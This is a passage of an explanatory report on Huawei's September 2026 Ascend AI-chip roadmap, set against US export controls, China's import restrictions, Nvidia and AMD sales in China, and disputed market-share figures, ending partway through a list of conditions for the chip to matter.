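# Huawei's September 2026 Ascend roadmap, US export controls and the AI race

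## Why can Nvidia and AMD no longer sell their best AI chips in China?

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and electronics, designs a line of chips called Ascend for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. On 17 September 2026 it brought forward the launch of its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027. Some commentators thought the earlier date could reshape the AI race between the United States and China, which depends heavily on computing power. That depends partly on the chip itself and partly on what else Chinese companies can buy.

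Nvidia, the world's largest supplier of AI chips, and its smaller rival AMD are both American companies. Nvidia once had the Chinese market almost to itself. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (ChinaTechNews, June 2026) quotes an Associated Press interview in which Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put its former share at about 95%. By December 2026 neither company could sell its best chips in China, and Nvidia had stopped shipping even the older chip that the US government allowed. This happened because both governments restricted the trade. Since 2022 the United States has limited exports through export controls, which are rules that require a licence (one that officials often refuse) to sell certain goods to certain countries. China has also limited imports since 2025.

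### What goes into an AI chip

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several. Inside the package, as the research group Epoch AI explains, a logic die does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it stores data and feeds it to the logic die. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory dies, which fits more capacity into a small area. Thousands of tiny wires connect the stack to the logic die through an interposer, a layer of silicon beneath both that usually carries only wiring. Assembling these parts is called packaging, and it is a difficult manufacturing step of its own. Nvidia's Blackwell generation joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM in one package.

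How much arithmetic a logic die can do depends heavily on its process node, the generation of manufacturing used to make it. Nodes are named in nanometres, and newer ones fit more transistors into the same area. This density matters a great deal because a single die cannot be much larger than about 850 square millimetres. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's new Rubin chips, fits roughly 224 million transistors into a square millimetre on the process it uses for them. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits 113 million on its best process in mass production, according to Epoch AI. A designer who has only the older node can put more silicon into each package, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect and a package with more parts has more ways to fail.

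Memory matters as much as logic because of the two jobs AI chips do, training and inference. Training builds a model by processing an enormous amount of data and repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which must exchange results constantly, so the links between chips matter as well as the speed of each chip. Inference runs the finished model for users. The chip first processes the user's prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, a stage called decode.

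An Nvidia H200 reads about 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory and performs about two quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (2 PFLOPS at FP8). If it runs a model with 80 billion parameters of one byte each, it has to read all 80 gigabytes to write one token, which takes about 17 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the arithmetic units are idle most of the time. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the chip can process the tokens together and read the parameters once, again in 17 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes about 0.8 seconds. Operators reduce the imbalance in decode, the stage that writes tokens, by serving many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters serves all of them. Decode still mostly needs memory bandwidth, while prefill, the stage that processes the prompt, mostly needs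 arithmetic, so a chip can be good at one and poor at the other.

A processor typically does about twice as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers (FP4) as on 8-bit numbers (FP8), so speeds quoted at different precisions aren't directly comparable. US regulators adjust for this with total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number. Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, and analysts often use TPP to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents". Both measures reflect only peak arithmetic speed, not memory, links between chips or software.

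### What the US controls are meant to deny China

The US controls act at three points, and it helps to keep them apart because they hurt different companies.

Controls on finished chips are meant to deny China ready-made computing power. Chips that exceed set technical limits need a licence. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including the H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

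In December 2024, the United States added controls on HBM to deny China a component for its own chips. HBM has its own paragraph in the US control list entry that covers AI chips. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and the US company Micron make nearly all the world's HBM. CXMT, China's leading memory maker, is still building up its HBM production. A Chinese designer with plenty of logic dies but little HBM can build chips that handle prefill tolerably but decode slowly.

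Controls on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making denser logic chips. The important ones are lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the most advanced kind, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. Epoch AI expects that SMIC won't get beyond a process equivalent to 5 nanometres until at least the end of the decade.

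Other rules cover contract manufacturing and stop foreign factories from producing advanced chips for Chinese designers. US sanctions cut Huawei off from TSMC as early as 2020 (Caixin Global, 2025). None of these controls has fully worked. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean makers. Memory and machines limit Huawei's output. The rules on finished chips, which Washington has rewritten most often, determine what Nvidia and AMD may sell.

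### Chips cut to fit the rules, 2022 to 2025

The US issued its first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that had both a processing score of 4,800 or more and links to other chips with a speed of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, and the newer H100 was far above both thresholds. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions for China that did the same arithmetic as the originals but were legal because their links were slower.

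In October 2023, the Commerce Department closed that gap. It dropped the test on links, so a chip could be controlled on its processing score alone. It also added a test of performance per square millimetre of silicon, which made it harder to avoid the controls by selling a smaller chip of the same quality. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the nearest applicable limit of 2,400.

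The limit on arithmetic speed made the H20 a poor chip for training but left it good for serving chatbots, so Chinese internet companies bought it in quantity. It performs about 0.3 PFLOPS at FP8, some 15% of the H200's rate, but reads four terabytes a second from memory. In the example above, the H20 would take more than five seconds to read the long prompt, compared with 0.8 on the H200, and 20 milliseconds to write each token, compared with 17. AMD also made a reduced chip for China, the MI308.

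Both companies still had large sales in China during this period. Nvidia reported $17.1 billion of revenue from China, including Hong Kong, across all its products in the year to January 2025. AMD reported about $6.2 billion for 2024, though much of that came from ordinary processors for computers and servers.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told both companies they would also need licences for the H20 and the MI308. The notice to Nvidia covered chips with the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed, strengths that the earlier ceiling had not limited. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter before the requirement took effect. It then wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. AMD took a charge of about $800 million.

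The administration changed course within three months. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. This formally reopened the market, but Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China for the quarter to July 2025 and only about $50 million for the next. Washington had been slow with the paperwork, and by then Chinese customers were also reluctant to buy.

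### Beijing closes its side

At the end of July 2025, about two weeks after the American reversal, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. Officials suspected that the chips could be secretly tracked or switched off, which Nvidia denied. Over the following weeks, the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20. In September, according to press reports, they told the largest internet firms to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia product made for China. That month, the competition regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law in connection with an old acquisition. Reuters reported in November that data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips.

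Beijing did all this by issuing guidance, applying pressure and withholding permission. Unlike the US, it did not publish a ban with set thresholds, so its policy is harder to document and easy to loosen when Chinese companies run short of computing power.

Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, gave a version of China's reasoning in September 2026. He argued that China could not accept being sold a chip one day and refused it the next, and that it was better to have something less advanced than to live with that worry. Xu has a commercial interest in this argument, since every chip that Nvidia does not sell is a possible order for Huawei's Ascend chips. But the events of 2025 support his point about reliability, because in that one year Washington permitted sales of Nvidia's H20, stopped them, and permitted them again for a fee.

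Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, drew the opposite lesson from the same events. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he said the company's share there had fallen to zero, and that he could not imagine any policymaker thinking this was a good idea. Zero fairly described the new data-centre chip orders Nvidia then expected from China, but later counts show that a substantial number of its chips were still reaching Chinese buyers.

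### The H200 opening of 2026

President Trump then made a bigger concession. In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, he said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, one behind Blackwell and two behind Rubin. Its processing score is more than six times that of the H20.

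In January 2026 the Commerce Department turned this into a rule. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such licences, but they would now judge applications case by case if the chip had a score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 is well within these limits and AMD's MI325X is just within them, but Blackwell chips exceed them. Exporters also had to meet conditions on security and on supply to American customers. The government collects its share through a 25% tariff, charged when the chips enter the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. This route lets it tax the chips as imports, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

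Washington then approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the bureau that issues the licences, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

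*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that by mid-July more companies had US licences to buy Nvidia's H200, but deliveries were still negligible. The first notable shipments entered China in August, when Beijing began to grant import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. In the following months, several large internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each, a tenth of that allowance.

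The rest, around 600,000 H200s, were in Hong Kong in early November awaiting Beijing's approval, according to AsiaOne's account of Reuters reporting. US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had presumably cleared US controls. This is the clearest sign that Beijing was the main obstacle to sales of this one chip in 2026.

On 17 November Colette Kress, who had become Nvidia's interim chief executive when Huang resigned the week before, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October and was no longer shipping any. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) confirms that Nvidia left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its forecast. Unsold chips in Hong Kong could explain the halt, but that is an inference.

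The sales figure and the stockpile are hard to reconcile. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys about 96,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Either Nvidia recorded most of the stored chips in another quarter or under another heading, or the Hong Kong number is too high. The $2.4 billion comes from Nvidia's own results, so it is the safer guide to what the company sold under licence that autumn.

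Two days after Kress spoke, the United States also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent time on advanced chips in foreign data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing score of 12 million, equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which is a small installation by the standards of AI training. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

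The same rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, through which Washington fears chips are leaking to China. It also narrows the ways a factory can show that a chip it makes for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. And it formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce since that May. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of past arrangements contestable, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change.

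The timing is awkward for Chinese firms that were keeping their permitted H200 chips abroad. The Chinese government has let few of those chips into the country, and the US government now wants a licence before a large foreign data centre may use new ones on the firms' behalf.

### Where things stand in December 2026

The two companies' positions differ, mostly because AMD's business in AI chips was always smaller and has drawn less attention from either government.

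| | Nvidia | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| What Washington permits | H200 and weaker chips, case by case, for approved buyers; Blackwell and Rubin are above the ceiling | MI308, and chips up to about the level of the MI325X, case by case; newer models are above the ceiling |
| What Beijing permits | Small lots of H200s under individual import licences; no large-scale imports | The same official preference for domestic chips; limits specific to AMD are unclear |
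| What is in fact sold | $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in the quarter to 25 October 2026; no shipments now and none in the forecast | About $390 million of MI308s in the last quarter of 2025, with about $100 million forecast for the next; later sales are hard to establish |

In December 2025, Caixin Global (2025) reported that AMD was proposing lower-specification chips for China but had not resumed shipments. But AMD's results for that quarter, published two months later, included the $390 million. Its forecast for early 2026 was much lower, and it warned investors not to count on more. AMD therefore shipped a modest quantity of a reduced chip to China under licence, and nothing suggests that its access to the market has widened since.

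Nvidia and AMD have had no lawful way to sell their top chips to customers in mainland China since October 2022. The chips they cannot sell there now include Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin and AMD's current flagships. Since November 2026, Nvidia has also been unable to sell any of its licensed data-centre chips there, at least for now.

The phrase is less accurate for 17 September, the day of Huawei's announcement. Nvidia was then in the middle of a quarter in which it sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China, more than 40 times its H20 revenue there in the same quarter a year earlier. The phrase is even less accurate as a description of the chips Chinese developers have access to. They own A800s, H800s and H20s from earlier years, and some have rented newer chips abroad.

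### Does Ascend outsell Nvidia in China?

Chinese companies, above all Huawei, have gained from this. At a press session around Huawei's September 2026 conference in Shanghai, a journalist asked Xu about Ascend's share of the Chinese market. Xu said that Nvidia's share was hard to calculate, but that on the data Huawei could count, Ascend should already have passed Nvidia. The fullest record of his answer is *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路* (2026), published on 6 October by the business news outlet Jiemian (界面新闻).

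That is a more careful statement than the article's headline, in which Ascend "has" overtaken Nvidia. Xu gave no percentages or period, and did not say whether Huawei was counting chips, money or computing power. His most important qualification is the one about countable data, because Nvidia chips reach Chinese users through resellers, server makers and smugglers as well as licensed sales, and a rival can see the licensed sales far better than the rest. A method that leaves out what is hard to count will tend to understate Nvidia's position.

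According to an independent count by the market research firm IDC, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 34% of the market, and Huawei shipped 572,000, or 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head followed with 7%, Cambricon with 5%, Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%. These figures imply a total of about two million chips. Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44%, from about 1.2 million in the same months of 2025, while Huawei's had risen from a little over 300,000.

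The Associated Press had already written in June 2026 that Chinese companies were overtaking Nvidia in their home market. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) described the two firms as set to dominate the market for AI servers. *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market* (Li) reported an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that put Huawei and Nvidia roughly level. Forecasts, estimates and shipment counts measure different things, and only IDC's count gives the number of chips for a stated period.

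Xu and IDC could both be right. Xu was speaking nearly three months after IDC's period ended, Nvidia's shipments were falling while Huawei's were rising, and the gap at mid-year was only 106,000 chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. If nearly all of them go to Chinese customers, Huawei would ship some 900,000 in the second half, a pace far above that of Nvidia's licensed sales in the autumn quarter. That assumption is reasonable because, according to Jiemian (界面新闻), Xu said in the same session that Ascend could not meet even domestic demand and that exports were tiny. Huawei therefore looks likely to lead in units for 2026 as a whole, although the evidence is against a Huawei lead in the first half.

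It is unclear which chips make up IDC's figure of 678,000 for Nvidia. Few can be licensed H200s, since deliveries were still negligible in mid-July. Some may be leftover H20s and workstation cards. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng, notes that IDC did not break down Nvidia's 34% share or say whether it included the B200 and B300. Nobody may lawfully sell those two Blackwell chips in mainland China.

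Whether Huawei or Nvidia ranked first in China by computing power in the first half of 2026 depends on which chips Nvidia sold. By processing score, an H20 is worth about 0.15 of an H100, and a B200 about 2.3. Nvidia's 678,000 chips would equal roughly 100,000 H100s if all were H20s and about 1.5 million if all were B200s, though neither extreme is realistic. Huawei's 572,000 chips would equal something like 340,000 H100s if they resembled the mix that Epoch AI expects for the year. Huawei may therefore have been well ahead of Nvidia or well behind, and the published shares are not enough to tell which.

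## What did Huawei announce in September 2026, and how was it read?

David Wang, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, presented the company's new chip timetable on 17 September 2026 at Huawei Connect, its annual conference in Shanghai. It replaced the timetable that Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, had presented at the same conference a year earlier. Comparing the two shows how much of the news was a better chip and how much was an earlier date.

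### The two roadmaps

Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, named four chips for release through 2028 and promised roughly one generation a year, each with double the computing power of the last. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT share a logic die but have different memory. The PR uses a cheaper kind of HBM because it is meant for work that mostly needs arithmetic, namely prefill and the recommendation systems that choose what shoppers and social media users see. The DT has faster memory for decode and training. The other two chips, the Ascend 960 and Ascend 970, are due later.

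Wang split the 960 in the same way. According to the Chinese account of the speech in 杨 (2026), *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, he said development had gone better than expected. The 960DT would come three quarters earlier than planned and the 960PR one quarter earlier. The 970 stays in 2028, and a new chip, the 980, follows in 2029.

In the table, speeds are in PFLOPS, and a figure in brackets is the 2025 target where it was different.

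| Chip | Date in 2025 plan | Date in 2026 plan | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Q1 2026 | already on sale | – | – | 1 | 2 |
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | large-scale supply from end of 2026 or early 2027 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 1 | 2 |
| 960DT | Q4 2027, as "960" | Q1 2027 | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | 2 | 4 |
| 960PR | Q4 2027, as "960" | Q3 2027 | 192 GB | 2.4 TB/s | 2 | 8 (4) |
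| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 288 GB | 14.4 TB/s | 3.6 (4) | 14 (8) |
| 980 | not in the plan | 2029 | 384 GB | 38.4 TB/s | 7.2 | 28 |

The dates and the 2025 targets come from Huawei. The memory and speed figures for the 960 and later chips come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian trade site's retelling of a report in The Register. The 960DT figures fit the totals in Wang's speech. He described a machine of 4,096 chips with up to 8,000 PFLOPS at FP8 and about a million gigabytes of HBM, or roughly 2 PFLOPS and 250 gigabytes per chip.

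So the 960DT is essentially the chip that Xu described in 2025, with an earlier date. The doubling in performance that Wang announced is relative to the 950, and Xu had promised the same. The memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second was probably Huawei's target all along too. Xu spoke of doubling the 950's bandwidth, which would give only 8, but he also said the 970 would have at least 1.5 times the bandwidth of the 960, and the 970's 14.4 is exactly 1.5 times 9.6.

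Huawei changed the specifications of the later chips. The 960PR is now due to reach 8 PFLOPS at FP4, double the 2025 target, and Shilov (2026) put this in the headline of *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*, for the hardware site Tom's Hardware. The 960PR would thus run four times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, rather than the usual twice. The 970's target is now much higher at FP4 and slightly lower at FP8. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, an article for Epoch AI, think Huawei is following leading AI developers, who are moving towards lower precision. As a result, the planned increase in speed from the 950 to the 970 depends on the number format, at sevenfold for FP4 and 3.6-fold for FP8.

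Huawei seems to have changed its dates fairly late. Its April slides still listed the Ascend 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027 (Huawei, 2026).

### What is due in the first quarter of 2027?

Accounts of the speech use different words for what will happen to the 960DT in that quarter. In the account that 杨 published, the chip will be "ready" (就绪). *华为轮值董事长汪涛：昇腾960芯片将提前至2027年一季度发布* (王, 2026), a report for the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, says it will go on sale. *华为全联接大会：昇腾960超节点正式发布！* (董, 2026), an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, says Huawei will release it. The difference matters for anyone planning a data centre, because a chip can be ready months before a customer can buy ten thousand units.

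The Atlas 960 SuperPoD, the large machine built from the chip, is due later than the chip itself. A SuperPoD, which Huawei also calls a supernode, links many chips closely enough that they work as one computer. 王 reports that the liquid-cooled version is due in the third quarter of 2027, while 董 reports that an air-cooled version is due that quarter and the liquid-cooled one in the fourth. The 2025 plan scheduled both the 960 chip and its SuperPoD for the fourth quarter of 2027, so the chip is now due three quarters earlier and the SuperPoD at most one quarter earlier.

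Huawei could sell the 960DT in smaller servers before then, and some customers would want it. Developers of the largest models would probably wait for the SuperPoD or use the previous generation, the 950DT. Xu suggested they would use the 950DT at a press session on the day of Wang's speech. According to Huawei's summary (2026), he said he believed a lot of model training from 2027 onwards would run on SuperPoDs built from that chip. He did not mention the 960DT in that answer.

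### Supernodes, superclusters and developers

Much of the speech was about the systems built around the chips. Wang argued that demand for computing is growing so fast that only very large systems can meet it. He estimated China's daily use of AI models at about 500 trillion tokens and expected it to be on the order of a million trillion by 2030.

Huawei has developed 11 chips around UnifiedBus, its technology for connecting the parts of these systems. They include the Ascend processors, Huawei's general-purpose Kunpeng processor, and chips that handle connections and storage. Huawei also showed an optical component called Hi-ONE, which turns electrical signals into light close to the processor. Wang said 5,500 of these components would replace 48,000 conventional optical modules in an Atlas 960 SuperPoD and save more than 550 kilowatts.

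AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, states that Huawei has shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers, whom Wang did not name. These are older machines built on the 910C, as 杨's account of the speech and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) report, although 董 attributes them to the new Ascend 950. The 910C system holds up to 384 chips, so 1,000 systems would contain at most 384,000.

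A year earlier, Xu had counted more than 300 such systems at over 20 customers. Huawei has since added about 700 systems and 350 customers, or about two systems for each new customer. The typical new buyer is evidently running far less than a company needs to train a leading model.

Wang also said Ascend had 5,270 monthly active developers. The Chinese account gives a rounded version of this figure for the open-source community around CANN, the software layer for programming Ascend chips, and says outsiders now make up 61% of CANN's developers. The count probably leaves out many engineers who run models on Ascend without taking part in that community, but it is still small for a company that claims more than four million Kunpeng developers.

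Xu made the admission about supply at the press session, where he said that Huawei could not meet even Chinese demand. When a journalist asked how Huawei would encourage model developers to train on Ascend, he said that persuasion was not the main problem. "We can only supply based on how much that's produced," he said, adding that he hoped Huawei's suppliers would expand faster. A company has much less reason to tell customers that it cannot deliver than to talk up demand, so the remark deserves more weight than most of what Huawei said that day.

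### How many chips are in a SuperPoD?

Articles about the announcement mention 4,096 chips, 15,488 chips and clusters of 100,000 or a million, sometimes as if these were competing figures for one product. Reuters reported that Wang did not say how many chips a single supernode could hold. The Chinese accounts give a number, and most of the other figures describe different machines or different years.

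| Chips | What the number refers to | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 384 | Atlas 900 SuperPoD, with the 910C | more than 1,000 deployed |
| 1,024 | Atlas 950 machine exhibited in July 2026 | shown to the public |
| 4,096 | Atlas 960 SuperPoD, 2026 plan | due in the second half of 2027 |
| 8,192 | Atlas 950 SuperPoD, 2025 plan | due in Q4 2026 |
| 15,488 | Atlas 960 SuperPoD, 2025 plan | replaced by 4,096 in the speech |
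| 100,000 | a cluster of about 24 SuperPoDs of 4,096 chips | used in a simulation |
| 256,000 | Atlas 950 SuperCluster | under deployment and testing |
| 1,000,000 | upper limit of the cluster design | a design limit |

Huawei has made its planned flagship much smaller. In Xu's plan, the Atlas 960 was to have 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS at FP8 (an EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). Wang's version has 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS. Xu had promised the same 8 EFLOPS for the Atlas 950, with twice as many chips, so a customer who buys one Atlas 960 SuperPoD in late 2027 will get about the computing power that Huawei had advertised for a single SuperPoD a year earlier. Huawei has not explained the change. Smaller units may be easier to wire and keep running, and customers can join many of them into a cluster.

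Some coverage still uses the 2025 chip count. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports clusters of 15,488 chips reaching 120 EFLOPS. At 8 PFLOPS per chip, the new FP4 speed of the 960PR, that many chips would reach 124 EFLOPS. The report seems to combine the 2025 chip count with the speed of a 2026 chip, though Huawei may still offer the larger cluster as an option.

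The status of the 8,192-chip Atlas 950 is less clear. 王 reports Huawei's claim that the 4,096-chip Atlas 960 is the industry's largest supernode, which would be odd if Huawei were about to deliver one twice that size. But Somala and Bye, writing a week after the conference, still described 8,192 chips as the plan.

The figure of 100,000 comes from Huawei's argument for building clusters out of SuperPoDs. Wang said that in a cluster of ordinary eight-chip servers, communication takes more than 40% of training time. In a simulation by a Huawei laboratory, a 100,000-chip cluster made of 4,096-chip SuperPoDs used 2.75 times as much of its arithmetic capacity as one made of eight-chip servers. These numbers are hard to reconcile. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would make training about 1.7 times as fast. For a 2.75-fold gain, the server cluster would have to lose nearly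 two thirds of its time to communication, or SuperPoDs would have to provide some further saving that Wang did not describe. Huawei also chose the comparison, and a measurement from a working cluster would be stronger evidence.

The million-chip figure got the most attention and is the furthest from a product. The market research firm Forrester had already recorded plans for a cluster of almost a million Ascend chips in 2027 in its note *Huawei Connect 2025*. In September 2026 Huawei named the underlying design Peerium. In its press release, Huawei (2026) described the largest real example as a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards that is "already being deployed". Its later summary of the press session described the cluster as "being deployed and tested". Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design arm HiSilicon, said at the session that the size suited the models of 10 to 40 trillion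 parameters that six or seven Chinese laboratories would try to train over the next two years. He added that power supply at a single Chinese data centre site also limits how large a cluster can be.

### Has Huawei kept to its 2025 plan?

The earlier date is worth only as much as Huawei's ability to keep it, and so far the record covers two chips.

Xu had promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026. In September he said that Huawei had launched it before the 950DT and that the volume available was "not very big". He did not say when the first customers received it. Huawei seems to have delivered the chip roughly as planned, but in small numbers.

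The 950DT is the better guide to the 960DT because it does the same job. Under the 2025 plan, it was due in the fourth quarter of 2026, together with the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. In September, Xu said that SuperPoDs with this chip were still in testing and that large-scale supply would begin at the end of the year or early in 2027. By that forecast, the chip will be on time or up to a quarter late. He called the training test results "pretty good" but gave no measurements.

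Wang's speech was more upbeat. According to the Chinese account of it, Ascend 950 supernodes are already in commercial use at scale, which is hard to reconcile with Xu's remark on the same day. Wang may have been counting systems with the 950PR, or systems smaller than those in the 2025 plan. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC* that Huawei would first display the Atlas 950 publicly that July, at an AI conference in Shanghai. According to 董, the machine on show had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the full size in the 2025 plan.

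Huawei has therefore kept close to its dates, but its production volumes and system sizes have lagged. If that pattern holds for the 960DT, Huawei could plausibly deliver the first chips early in 2027, but not large numbers that spring. The 950DT should also reach large-scale supply only around the turn of the year, and its successor is due within three months of that. Huawei would then have to make both chips at once, with suppliers that cannot meet demand for one, or end production of the 950DT early, and it has not said which it will do.

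### How commentators read it

Thompson (2026) made the boldest claim in *China's AI superchip set to reshape the 'arms race'*, an article for the technology magazine New Atlas. Thompson presented the 960DT as a rival to Nvidia's current models and suggested that the chip could free China from US restrictions on its AI development. The article's full headline adds "as early as January", but Huawei named only a quarter, and January is the earliest month that fits.

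The Associated Press also saw China gaining ground, writing that the announcement "highlights the narrowing gap" between China and the US in AI (ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the agency that Huawei had achieved the upgrade in just a year, far quicker than before, and that this would heighten American anxiety. He was comparing the Atlas 960 with the Atlas 950, which the agency says Huawei rolled out in late 2025. But the full-size Atlas 950 was still in testing in September 2026, and the Atlas 960 will not be on sale before the third quarter of 2027. The two announcements were a year apart, as Xu had promised, but the interval between deliveries isn't known yet.

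Chen also thought the timing, shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, showed Beijing's confidence. Officials in both capitals may have taken it that way, but Huawei had held its 2025 conference in the same week of September.

Other headlines made a narrower claim. According to The Register's, preserved in the link from ServerNews, the new chips could become "China's best option". The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a preview published on the morning of the speech, also treated Huawei's chips as the strongest Chinese alternative. Both headlines could be right even if Thompson is wrong, because the best chip Chinese companies can buy may still be far behind what American companies use. The preview also described an ambition to compete globally, but Xu said that day that he had no plans for a full international launch. Four days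 later, Shilov reported that Huawei had shelved its global rollout.

Reuters was more cautious about the engineering. It noted that joining many weaker chips works well only if they can exchange information quickly enough, and that Nvidia's hardware and software tools are already popular with developers. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) likewise gave connections and clustering as much prominence as the chip that would arrive nine months early.

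In *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, the graphics chip industry analyst Peddie (2026) was most interested that Huawei had "moved its own deadlines". Peddie summed up the event as "capacity still short" and warned that some of the numbers still needed a datasheet, in which a manufacturer commits itself to detailed specifications. The warning is fair, because the roadmap gives peak speeds and Huawei has not published measurements of a working 960DT.

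Chinese commentary focused on delivery. 董 described Huawei's progress from the 2025 roadmap to the machine shown in July and then to commercial use, and cited a report by Tencent's technology news service that Huawei was moving its AI strategy faster into the delivery stage. The case is weaker than it looks, because 董 attributes to the new 950 the 1,000 systems that Huawei had built from the old 910C. 董 also points out, as most coverage did not, that the 2025 plan had a single date for the whole 960 series, so "three quarters early" compares one chip with the date for the whole series.

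Somala and Bye took the accelerated roadmap into account and concluded that Huawei will "almost certainly not" close the gap with Nvidia by 2030. They estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, measured as the number of chips times the speed of each, and they expect it to remain around four years behind. Their forecast depends on assumptions about Chinese manufacturing that could prove too pessimistic. Still, releasing one chip nine months earlier is a modest gain against a four-year lag, and it shortens the lag only if Huawei can make the chip in quantity.

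These commentators disagree less than their headlines suggest. Most could accept that the 960DT will be the best Chinese training chip of 2027, that it will arrive earlier than expected, and that Huawei will not be able to make enough. They differ over which of these points matters most to the contest between the United States and China.

### What would have to be true for the chip to reshape the race

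Thompson's claim is easier to test as four conditions, all of which have to hold. The first three concern the speed of each chip, the number of chips, and the share of that speed Chinese developers' software can use. Multiplied together, these quantities determine how much computing power the developers gain from a new chip, so a very low figure for one can cancel high figures for the others. The fourth condition is that the gain is large enough to matter next to the computing power American companies have.

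- The chip must be good enough. For a Chinese company the comparison is with what it can lawfully buy, which is a fairly low bar. For the race between the two countries the comparison is with the chips that Nvidia will be selling in 2027.
- Huawei must make enough of them. This depends on the supply of logic dies and HBM, and Xu's own remarks make it the most doubtful condition for 2027.
- Developers must be able to use it. They need software that lets them train and run leading models on Ascend at reasonable cost and without months of extra work.
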